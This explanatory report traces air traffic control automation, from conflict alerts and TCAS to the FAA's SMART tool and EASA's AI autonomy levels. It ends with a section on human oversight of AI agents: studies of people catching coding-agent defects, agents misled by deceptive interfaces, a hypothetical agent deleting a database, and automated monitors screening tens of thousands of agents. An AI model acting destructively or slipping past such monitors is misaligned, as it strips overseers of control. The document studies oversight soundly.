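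The software eventually has to be used with real traffic. The National Research Council advised introducing tools gradually, allowing for differences between facilities, watching closely how people use the tools and preparing to respond quickly to what goes wrong. Real use can also reveal problems that earlier work missed. Separately, the Council wrote that the designers of the collision avoidance system in airliners had given human factors considerable thought but could have looked earlier at how pilots and controllers would interact. Complicated interactions emerged later and forced changes to procedures, training and software. The Council thought better models and more complex simulations could have predicted some of these problems.

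A cautious introduction might begin with software that only gives advice, then let it send a few kinds of routine clearance in quiet sectors while controllers could still handle all the traffic by hand. Accidents are too rare to guide decisions about expanding the software's role, so the operator would have to watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as late alerts, overridden clearances and conflicts that a controller noticed before the software did. Only long use can show whether controllers become complacent or lose their manual skills. But a year of safe nights with 12 aircraft in a sector is weak evidence that an afternoon with 36 would be safe, so the operator would have to collect new evidence each time the traffic or the software's authority increased.

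## Deployed tools and why the controller keeps the decision

Most tools in service have stayed at the first step toward higher automation. They warn of conflicts or help controllers test a plan, and the controller decides what to tell the pilot. The main exception is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works in the cockpit and overrides the controller in the last seconds before a possible collision.

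| Tool | How far ahead it looks | What it provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | About 2 minutes | A warning | Controller |
| US conflict probe, originally URET | Up to 20 minutes | Warnings, and checks of trial plans | Controller |
| iFACTS, United Kingdom | Up to 18 minutes | Predictions, and checks of possible clearances | Controller |
| TCAS | Less than a minute | An instruction to climb or descend | Software, and the pilots fly it |
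| SMART, United States | Hours or longer | Proposed routes and departure times | Traffic managers and airlines |

### Warnings and predictions

Short-term conflict alert is the simplest of these tools. It projects each aircraft's current track and rate of climb a short way ahead, and flashes the labels of any two aircraft on the radar display if they would come too close. It is a safety net for conflicts that everyone has missed. A basic version ignores clearances, so an aircraft cleared to climb to 33,000 feet beneath another at 34,000 may trigger the alert even though it is about to level off.

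The US probe grew out of AERA. MITRE's prototype, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), was trialled at the Indianapolis and Memphis centres in the late 1990s, and the FAA later extended it to other en route centres. According to *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), the tool was then available at the radar associate's position. The radar controller, who talked to the pilots, therefore depended on a colleague to pass on the tool's predictions. The FAA planned to give the radar controller the same functions.

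In the United Kingdom, NATS introduced iFACTS (interim Future Area Control Tools Support) at its Swanwick centre in 2011. It replaced paper flight strips and shows its predictions of aircraft paths to the controller who talks to the pilots. The controller enters each clearance, and the software recalculates the aircraft's path, shows which pairs of aircraft will come close and warns if an aircraft departs from its clearance. The controller can also check whether an altitude is free before offering it to a pilot. As with the early AERA packages, the predictions are only as accurate as the clearances the controller enters.

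### The FAA's test of resolution advisories

Hah and colleagues tested software that also proposed solutions to the conflicts it predicted, but only once the controller began to enter a clearance. If the controller of the two converging airliners opened the altitude menu, for example, the software might offer 33,000 feet. This advice is more modest than Auto-Resolver's complete new routes, and it comes after the controller has already decided to act.

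Twelve certified controllers from US en route centres worked simulated high-altitude traffic with and without the advisories. They solved potential conflicts quickly when they had the advisories, and most of their ratings favoured the tool. But their workload and the time and distance that aircraft flew didn't change. That is plausible for advice given so late in the process, since the controller still has to keep track of the traffic, judge the proposal and give the clearance. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a small reduction in workload.

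The software also sometimes recommended an altitude meant for traffic going the other way, as the 2007 version of Auto-Resolver could, and controllers had to work around these recommendations. Hah and colleagues thought the tool would be useful "with a few modifications". It is unclear whether the FAA ever put it into service.

### TCAS, the exception

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, altitude and closing speed. It first warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. If a collision still seems possible, it tells them to climb or descend. At cruising altitude, this instruction comes about 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. If both have TCAS, the units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

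The system protects against collisions, not losses of separation. It would probably give no such instruction to the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, because they are due to pass 2.8 miles apart. The head-on pair in the takeover example, closing at 16 miles a minute, would get one when they were about

16 × (35/60) = 9.3 nautical miles apart.

They would then be about 16 seconds from losing separation, which is too little time for an ordinary turn or descent to prevent it. TCAS therefore takes the decision from the controller only when the usual methods can no longer work in time. The controller's radar picture may also be several seconds old, which matters much more with 16 seconds left than with eight minutes left.

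International rules now transfer authority and accountability together. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path, and is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre until the crew reports that the conflict is over. NASA's 2012 design divided accountability less clearly because it made responsibility joint.

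### The Überlingen collision

The order of precedence was much less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was working two positions while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his display and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert on their own system and tried to call him, but could not get through.

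| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent by radio |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev would probably have been safe if its crew had climbed. The controller's instruction might also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, but he didn't know that the Boeing's crew had a TCAS instruction to descend.

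German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late, that the Tupolev's crew had acted against TCAS, and that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the main protection against collisions, with TCAS as an addition. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, did not explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS over a controller's conflicting instructions until after Überlingen.

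TCAS handles one encounter for less than a minute, so its success would be weak evidence about software that manages a whole sector. But the accident is directly relevant to any design in which a controller and software can both send instructions to the same aircraft. Even if both have workable plans, the crew needs to know in advance which one to follow.

### SMART, for traffic managers

The newest US system works much further from the moment of danger. The FAA launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes its purpose as preventing congestion by coordinating schedules and routes before departure. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and controller staffing. It uses predictive machine learning instead of generative AI,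 according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

The tool's proposals pass through several people. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers still separate the aircraft. Airlines can also refuse a new route. A poor recommendation would usually waste time or fuel, but a wrong forecast could also send too many aircraft into one sector, and its controllers would have to handle them.

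Phillip Buckendorf, head of SMART's developer, Air Space Intelligence, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the system is "not about automating air traffic control" and that the traffic manager makes every decision. The FAA takes the same position. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not judge its effect on controllers. It added that new technology should complement controllers' judgment, not replace it.

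The early results are small. By 10 November, the FAA had counted 180 rerouted flights that saved an average of ten minutes each, or 30 hours in total over 50 days. The agency handles more than 44,000 flights a day. These savings cover only flights that took a new route, so they don't show whether delays fell overall. Delta Air Lines told the Atlanta newspaper that local FAA facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, which suggests that managers do reject some but doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones.

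The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November. Lawmakers had asked in October about a planned 90-day evaluation, which would have lasted until 20 December if it started at launch. Officials say they tested the system in phases and trained staff before expanding it. But 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had seen no substantive proof of validation (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They also asked what would happen in an outage. A telecommunications failure had stopped departures nationwide on 13 November, but the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

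### Why the tools stayed advisory

In 1998, the National Research Council made the clearest written case for limiting automation to advice. Its panel accepted highly automated decisions for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For tasks with more, it recommended that software only suggest a preferred option. Anyone who wanted to automate these tasks further would have to prevent losses of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork. They would also have to counteract complacency, ensure recovery from failures and provide a way to resolve conflicts if aircraft lost separation.

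The panel's recommendation justifies leaving decisions to controllers better than it explains why the FAA did so. The FAA had cancelled the platform for AERA's automatic stages four years earlier, and the probe that survived already left decisions to controllers. The panel also judged that better ground tools could raise efficiency without radical changes in authority, so it was partly endorsing the direction the FAA was taking.

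The test results are a more basic reason for leaving the decision with the controller. Aircraft lost separation too often under NASA's automated system in 2010, and the better 2012 version was tested for far too short a time to show it was safe for routine use. Even an authority with no objection to automatic clearances would have had trouble justifying them on this evidence.

Incomplete data link explains part of the delay, since European controllers were still giving most clearances by voice in 2025. The National Research Council also wanted pilots to load each data link message themselves, and wanted voice kept for unusual or urgent instructions. But missing data link doesn't explain why controllers still choose the clearances, because software could choose them for controllers to read aloud.

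There is also some documentary support for legal responsibility as a reason to leave the decision with controllers. Contissa, a legal researcher writing in about 2011, observed that liability in air traffic management fell mainly on operators such as controllers and pilots, and expected automation to change this. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. An organisation might reasonably hesitate to give software a decision if its staff could still be prosecuted for the result. That motive is an inference, though, and neither Contissa's work nor the convictions show that liability stopped any particular system.

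Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, writes in an article for allAfrica that no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems. South Africa doesn't require it either. Without a requirement, advisory tools may be easier to introduce, but regulators may have no established way to approve software that acts alone. Certification is still often cited as an obstacle, and the former controller Ross Sagun says in *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?* (Eadicicco, 2025) that AI changes too quickly to certify easily. Europe has begun to work out its own approach to certification.

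The evidence that unions kept tools advisory is weaker. The US union's statement describes what it wants but doesn't show that it has blocked any tool, and the FAA expanded SMART nationwide without involving the union in the design. A tool that took over separating aircraft would probably meet more resistance, and controllers could make it fail by refusing to rely on it.

Cost overruns on AERA's computer system helped to end the programme, but cost is a weaker explanation today. The United States is now spending $12.5 billion on modernising air traffic control, including an $875 million contract for SMART and related software, and has chosen to use its new AI to manage traffic flow.

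### When approval adds work but not safety

Keeping a person in charge of each decision is not automatically the safer choice. Suppose software proposes a resolution for every conflict and a controller must approve it. Let u be the share of proposals that are unsound, c the share of those that the controller catches and corrects, and s the share of sound proposals that the controller replaces with something unsound. Approval makes the decisions safer only if

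u × c > (1 − u) × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes 10,000 proposals, one in 1,000 is unsound, and the controller catches 80 percent of the unsound ones. The controller then corrects eight proposals. If the controller also spoils one sound proposal in 1,000, that adds about ten new mistakes, so the 10,000 checks make the result slightly worse. If one proposal in 100 is unsound, the same controller corrects 80 and still spoils about ten, so the checks are well worth doing.

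At Überlingen, one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of a sound automatic one. The FAA's study of resolution advisories fits the complaint about workload, because controllers who kept every decision reported no reduction in workload. The third stage of NASA's 2012 experiment fits that complaint less well, because controllers had seldom consulted Auto-Resolver before a loss of separation.

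The formula also leaves out what controllers gain by deciding. They learn where each aircraft is going and stay in practice in case the software fails. The National Research Council counted their ability to solve problems and negotiate with other controllers, dispatchers and pilots among the strengths worth preserving. A controller can use those strengths eight minutes before a conflict, for instance by agreeing on a shorter route with the next sector, but 30 seconds before one there is no time to negotiate and approval mostly adds delay. The argument against human approval is therefore strong for TCAS and much weaker for conflicts several minutes away, at least until software makes very few mistakes.

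### What controllers report about tools in service

Controllers who still make the decisions may lose practice if they rely on a tool to find conflicts. For her doctorate at the University of Cape Town, Hendrikse surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. Her key findings include complacency, overreliance and declining manual skills. Controllers also reported that automation failures increased their workload, and most said they used workarounds because their systems didn't work well together.

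Hendrikse's account of the survey varies. The abstract of her *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (2025) does not list complacency or skill loss among the results. It reports that controllers follow procedures whether or not they are accurate, that failures greatly increase workload, and that most participants distrust AI. No participant could describe how air traffic management already used AI, so their distrust probably reflects general opinion more than experience with a particular tool.

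The survey can't show that automation caused the problems. Respondents may have noticed a real decline in their skills, or they may have repeated a familiar worry about automation. Controllers in the monitoring experiments were poor judges of their own performance. Hendrikse also cites a 69 percent rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022, but general aviation is largely private and light aircraft, and the comparison is with a pandemic year, when people flew less. To isolate the effect of a tool, researchers would have to test controllers' manual skills before it arrived and after a year or two of use, alongside similar controllers who kept working without it.

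## What EASA's AI levels would allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, is also concerned about controllers losing practice. In March 2024, it published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sorts AI systems into six levels by how much authority the user keeps. The paper describes the evidence EASA expects to ask for before approving software that has learned its behaviour from data, but it isn't binding.

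### The six levels

EASA starts from the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 and adds a definition of authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. In air traffic control, the two parties are the controller and the software.

| Level | Who decides | What the controller can override | What the controller monitors | Air traffic example |
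|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Controller | Everything, because the software only informs | The traffic | Software predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend |
| 1B, assistance | Controller, with the software's suggestions | Any suggestion | The traffic and the suggestions | Software suggests a descent to 33,000 feet, and the controller gives the clearance |
| 2A, cooperation | Controller, or software under the controller's direction | Every decision and action | Each decision and how the software carries it out | The controller approves the descent, and the software sends it |
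| 2B, collaboration | Controller and software, each making some decisions | Every action | The traffic and the software's work, as part of a shared picture | Software separates some flights, and the division of flights changes with the traffic |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Software | Selected decisions and actions, when safety requires it | Mainly alerts | Software separates all routine traffic |
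| 3B, non-supervised automation | Software | Nothing | Nothing, because no controller is involved | Software separates drones with nobody supervising |

Only the 1A example comes from EASA's own air traffic cases. It could help with a recurring problem in NASA's trials, in which aircraft climbed faster or slower than predicted and caused late conflicts. For the other levels, EASA's examples mainly involve aircraft: a suggested radio frequency that the pilot can amend (1B), an automatic landing that the pilot can abandon (2A), a virtual co-pilot (2B) and an operator supervising a fleet of drones (3A).

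Tools with the same name can have different EASA levels. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's presentation for the agency, lists conflict detection and resolution as a use of AI in air traffic management. Software that only detected conflicts would be at level 1A, but software that resolved them could be anywhere from 1B to 3B.

The line between 1B and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA first says that the user carries out every action at level 1, but later notes that software may act automatically at level 1 without affecting the classification. It also puts software that automatically carries out a user's decision at 2A. A tool that sends a descent instruction by data link after the controller approves it could therefore fit either level. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would make this tool 2A.

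### Where authority moves

At level 2A, the software helps controllers reach their own goals, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. For example, the software might always transfer aircraft to the next radio frequency and send whatever clearances the controller has approved. The controller and the software don't need a shared understanding of the traffic.

At level 2B, the controller and the software pursue a common goal and can redivide the work as they go. If storms closed part of a sector, the software might take on six more flights while the controller rerouted the rest, and resolve conflicts among those six without asking the controller about each one. They must communicate constantly, perhaps in ordinary language. EASA calls the result shared situation awareness, though it acknowledges that software has only a "situation representation". At both 2A and 2B, the full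 range of tasks the software may perform stays fixed.

EASA gives the user full authority at 2A and partial authority at 2B, but its example of an automatic landing complicates this. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without approval, and the software does this if it decides to continue the landing and the pilot has to intervene to stop it. The more useful test is probably whether the user is expected to check each decision. By that test, a controller who checks every clearance before it goes out is working at 2A, and one who is busy with other aircraft while the software sends clearances is working at 2B.

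Levels 2B and 3A differ in when the controller can intervene. At 2B, the controller must be able to intervene in every action, while at 3A they can override the software only when safety requires it, normally after an alert. As with SESAR's scales, the level can depend on how much time the controller has. A machine-learning version of NASA's 2012 system could meet the 2B condition for a conflict found ten minutes ahead but not for one found 90 seconds ahead. EASA classifies a system by the highest level it reaches, so the whole system would then be at 3A.

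Accountability is supposed to change at the same boundary. EASA says that the user "consistently remains accountable" at level 2, and that level 3 will need special consideration because authority passes to the software. Its view that level 2 leaves accountability unchanged is hard to accept for 2B, where controllers would have less authority but would still answer for decisions that they had not approved and might not have seen. NASA's 2012 rules, by contrast, excused controllers for conflicts the software missed.

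### What EASA requires for the person

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the software and recover from its failures. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

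EASA wants the software to explain how it reached a result, giving users understandable, reliable and relevant information in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Engineers and accident investigators need to know how the model works, but a controller needs a reason such as "descending the other aircraft would create a new conflict". The controller might have time to consider that reason eight minutes before a conflict, but with one minute left may only have time to read the instruction. An explanation can also make a mistake look sensible. For example, if the software has the wrong altitude for an aircraft, it may reason correctly from that altitude and still produce a dangerous clearance.

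**Allocation of tasks.** The developer must describe who does what, and may not give the same task to the person and the software at once. This rule addresses the overlapping resolutions that contributed to losses of separation in NASA's 2010 simulation. But dividing up the flights is not enough to satisfy it, because when one of the controller's flights conflicts with one of the software's, both could try to resolve the conflict. The developer would also have to specify which of them handles such conflicts.

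**Workload.** A right to check every decision is worth little without the time to do it. In the most automated stage of NASA's 2012 experiment, controllers and software sent 709 changes of route, altitude or speed in 20 sector-hours, or about 35 an hour in each sector. If a controller spent 30 seconds (an invented figure) checking each change, that would take

35 × 0.5 = 17.5 minutes of every hour.

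The controller would also have to talk to pilots and look for conflicts the software had missed. With twice as many changes, checking alone would take 35 minutes. A system might therefore qualify as 2A even if, in busy traffic, the controller approved clearances without properly checking them.

Developers have to describe how people will use the system both when it is working normally and when it is working badly. For a controller, this should include what happens to aircraft that are halfway through the software's instructions when the controller takes over. The description would also have to state the traffic level, because a takeover procedure that works with 15 aircraft may not work with 36.

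**Training and skill.** EASA asks developers to state what training, qualifications and skills they assume each user has. Waller lists loss of skills, gaps in competence and the need to adapt training among the subjects of EASA's ethics assessment. This is a start, but a safety case that relies on a controller's manual skills needs evidence that the controller will keep them after years of using the software.

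EASA also wants user representatives to take part in planning, designing, testing and approving a system, and developers to document this involvement. That would address the US controllers' union's complaint that it was left out of SMART's development, but would not give a union a veto.

After trying the DEMA assistant, the Swedish controllers said they worried about getting out of practice. Involvement alone can't resolve that worry, so EASA would have to address it through its requirements on training and skill loss. The safest way to meet those requirements might be to let the software do less.

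### Matching the levels to the European ATM Master Plan

The 2025 edition of the Master Plan describes the controller as a director, supervisor or safeguarder, and EASA describes automation as directed, supervised or safeguarded. Both use the same three degrees of authority (full, partial and limited), so most of the levels are easy to match.

| Master Plan level | Nearest EASA level | Controller's authority |
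|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | 1A | Full |
| 1, decision support | 1B | Full |
| 2, resolution support | 2A | Full |
| 3, conditional automation | 2B | Partial |
| 4, confined automation | 3A | Limited |
| No such level | 3B | None |

The match is loose because automation doesn't have to use AI. NASA's Auto-Resolver followed a procedure that engineers had written, so under the 2024 paper it would have no AI level, even though it sent clearances by itself. A trained model that did the same job would fall within EASA's scheme, although the controller's role would be unchanged.

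A system can also combine a trained model with conventional software. Suppose the model predicts climb rates, and the software uses them to resolve conflicts and send clearances. EASA's classification excludes tasks done by conventional parts of a system, so the model might be rated 1A while the whole system was at level 3 of the Master Plan. The low AI level would be a poor guide to how closely the controller needed to watch the system.

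A system can move between the Master Plan's levels as it runs, but its EASA level stays the same after approval and reflects the most that the software can do, even if controllers mostly use it for less. EASA has since added a level 0 for AI that collects and analyses information without dealing directly with a user. The Master Plan's level 0, by contrast, includes tools that controllers look at all day.

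### How critical the software is

A low AI level wouldn't guarantee approval. Air traffic software also receives a software assurance level, from 1 (most demanding) to 4 (least demanding), which determines how rigorously its developers must show that it works. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept trained components only at assurance levels 3 and 4 if they had learned from labelled examples, and only at level 4 if they had learned from unlabelled data. It also limited the guidance to models that stop learning before approval.

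These limits could matter more to controllers than whether a tool is classed as 1B or 2A. A trained tool that only recommended headings might be too critical to approve if controllers had no time to check them, while one that automatically sent routine frequency changes might be acceptable. Approval would depend on the safety assessment for each use.

EASA reports that some applicants have avoided machine learning because it is hard to meet aviation's safety standards with it, and have turned to AI that reasons from stored knowledge instead. In its 2026 paper, EASA says the effort put into meeting those standards should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the software. A tool may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. In a control room, though, few people could independently verify a complicated resolution before it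 was needed.

### The state of the rules

EASA wrote the concept paper to prepare for formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal covered "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming" (levels 1 and 2) and was open for consultation for three months.

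The first proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In its terms of reference for this work, EASA lists the rules on controller licensing, air traffic services and ground equipment among those affected. Controllers will learn more from the second proposal, because it could change what they must be trained to do and what their employers must prove.

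The EU's AI Act explains much of the timing. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, good data, transparency and human oversight. Its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law, and EASA describes its proposal as a response to the high-risk requirements. The aim is to build those requirements into aviation's own approval system, so that developers don't face two unrelated sets of rules. The EU revised the Act in 2026. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also amended the aviation law, and the final regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

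Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026) says the draft adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) and AI that reasons from rules and knowledge. At this level, the user might be remote or absent.

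A private blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two kinds of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. This would avoid lapses caused by boredom, but the separate system, like any backup layer, would need independent data to be much use.

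The blog also reports that EASA would let developers run software in shadow operation to gather evidence, and would sometimes lower the required assurance level by one step if the software made operations safer overall. The 2024 paper allowed no such reduction for trained components. The change would address the complaint that certification takes account of the harm new software might do but not the accidents it might prevent. To get the reduction for automated separation, a developer would first have to show that the software made operations safer overall, and the trials so far are much too short to show this.

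In September 2026, EASA's list of its recent work included the November 2025 proposal and the draft third issue, but no final opinion or decision on either. The Master Plan's target for 2035 corresponds roughly to level 2A, which the proposal covers. Its target for 2045 corresponds to level 3A, for which EASA has published only draft guidance and still asks who would be responsible for the software's decisions.

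## What the trials imply for human oversight of AI systems

EASA's guidance covers AI in aviation. Companies in other industries now rely on people to catch the mistakes of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks, such as writing software, with little direction. Controllers in the automation trials had a similar job, but the software they supervised did one narrow task.

### From automation to AI

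Mica Endsley, who devised the SAGAT awareness test, makes the comparison in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Her title refers to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Endsley argues that this warning still applies to AI, and that AI adds new problems because people have trouble understanding it, adapting to it and seeing its limitations. Someone supervising an AI agent may have no rule as simple as the one a controller could quickly learn about TSAFE, that it only turned aircraft.

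*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the annotated text of *Article 14*, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

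High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, so Article 14 probably won't cover most of the coding agents that researchers have studied. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in objecting that "there is no evidence that it actually works", because people do catch some mistakes. But the experiments below suggest that they also miss many.

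### Experiments with people supervising AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand in. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a defect that the test didn't catch in two. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

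In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
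|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 fixed without a targeted check |

Participants rarely accepted the code without checking it further. More often, they ran a check that could not have found the defect, such as asking the agent to review its own work. In five cases, they had the evidence but misread it. A controller who scans the display without comparing two converging aircraft makes a similar mistake.

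Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results from the first. At least one had begun to suspect a trap, which someone doing ordinary work would have less reason to do. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

Professional developers who use coding agents seem to do most of their checking after the agent has finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. These users set limits for the agent, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent work. Many kept tasks small so that mistakes would be easier to contain.

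In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who supervise several AI agents at once, and eight said they usually ran three. In a separate experiment, 16 developers tried a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. They completed work 63 percent faster and supervised one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. A conflict list has the same limitation, since it shows controllers where to look but they still have to judge the solution.

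### Where the comparison breaks down

Air traffic control has an unusually clear definition of failure, because radar can measure a loss of separation regardless of what anyone intended. Whether an AI agent's code is wrong depends on what it was supposed to do, which may not have been fully written down. A missed conflict also becomes visible within minutes as the aircraft converge, while an agent's mistake in handling refunds could go unnoticed for months.

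An AI agent may keep a faulty result and reuse it, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls contamination. The paper treats a cascade, in which one error influences several later events, as a separate problem. In either case, a supervisor who finds the mistake may also have to check the later work it affected.

People supervising AI systems can have much more or much less time to step in than an air traffic controller has. Developers can usually review code for as long as they like before releasing it. Some of the people interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that redirecting an agent in the middle of a task worked poorly, so they stopped it and started again, which a controller can't do with an aircraft. But if an agent deletes a database, its supervisor may have had no time to step in and no warning that the deletion was coming. Someone has to set limits on actions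 like this beforehand.

Supervisors may also lack an independent check. TCAS measures the distance between aircraft without relying on ground software, so it can catch a conflict that the software has missed. Some participants in the coding experiment asked the agent that wrote the code to also test it. An agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

Controllers have to qualify before they can work a sector, but almost anyone can supervise a coding agent. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Being able to do the work oneself seemed to help, which fits the concern about controllers losing their manual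 skills.

Finally, an AI agent may meet people who want to mislead it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies people who watch an agent use deceptive websites and apps and can approve or veto its actions. The air traffic trials included faulty data and unexpected manoeuvres, but no pilot was trying to trick the software, so the trials provide little evidence about how well people supervise a system that someone is deliberately deceiving.

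### From 36 aircraft to 30,000 agents

In NASA's most automated stage in 2012, each sector had a threshold of 36 aircraft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, says about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

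August has 744 hours, so these figures imply roughly

1,000,000,000 / (30,000 × 744) = 45 decisions per agent per hour.

A person supervising 36 of these agents would face about 1,600 decisions an hour, or one every two seconds. In NASA's most automated stage, controllers and software together sent about 35 changes an hour in each sector. Many of the agents' decisions are presumably as minor as opening a file, so they aren't equivalent to clearances, but there would still be too many for anyone to check individually.

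Anthropic therefore leaves nearly all the checking to software. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. NASA never tested management by exception on this scale. Its controllers sent more than half of the changes themselves, so their good results can't show how well people would supervise agents whose work they almost never see.

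The safety of such a system depends mainly on what the automatic monitors miss. One block in 47,000 works out to more than 21,000 blocks a month, but the monitor could be catching nearly every harmful action or only half. To estimate the misses, someone would have to check a sample of the actions it allowed, or plant harmful ones and count how many got through.

No controller could have taken over 90 aircraft by hand in the 2007 simulation, and nobody could take over the work of 30,000 AI research agents. But supervisors of research agents have a large advantage over controllers, because they can usually stop the agents without harming anyone. Stopping is less safe once other people depend on what the agents are running, such as a payment system, and it helps only if someone notices in time that something is wrong.

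### Lessons that still apply

Despite these differences, an organisation that relies on people to correct an AI system should test whether they can. Full authority did not help participants in the 2007 simulation keep up with three times the usual traffic. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, while in an experiment testers could plant faults at unexpected times and measure how many people find them and how quickly.

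Each system needs its own test because systems with similar accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

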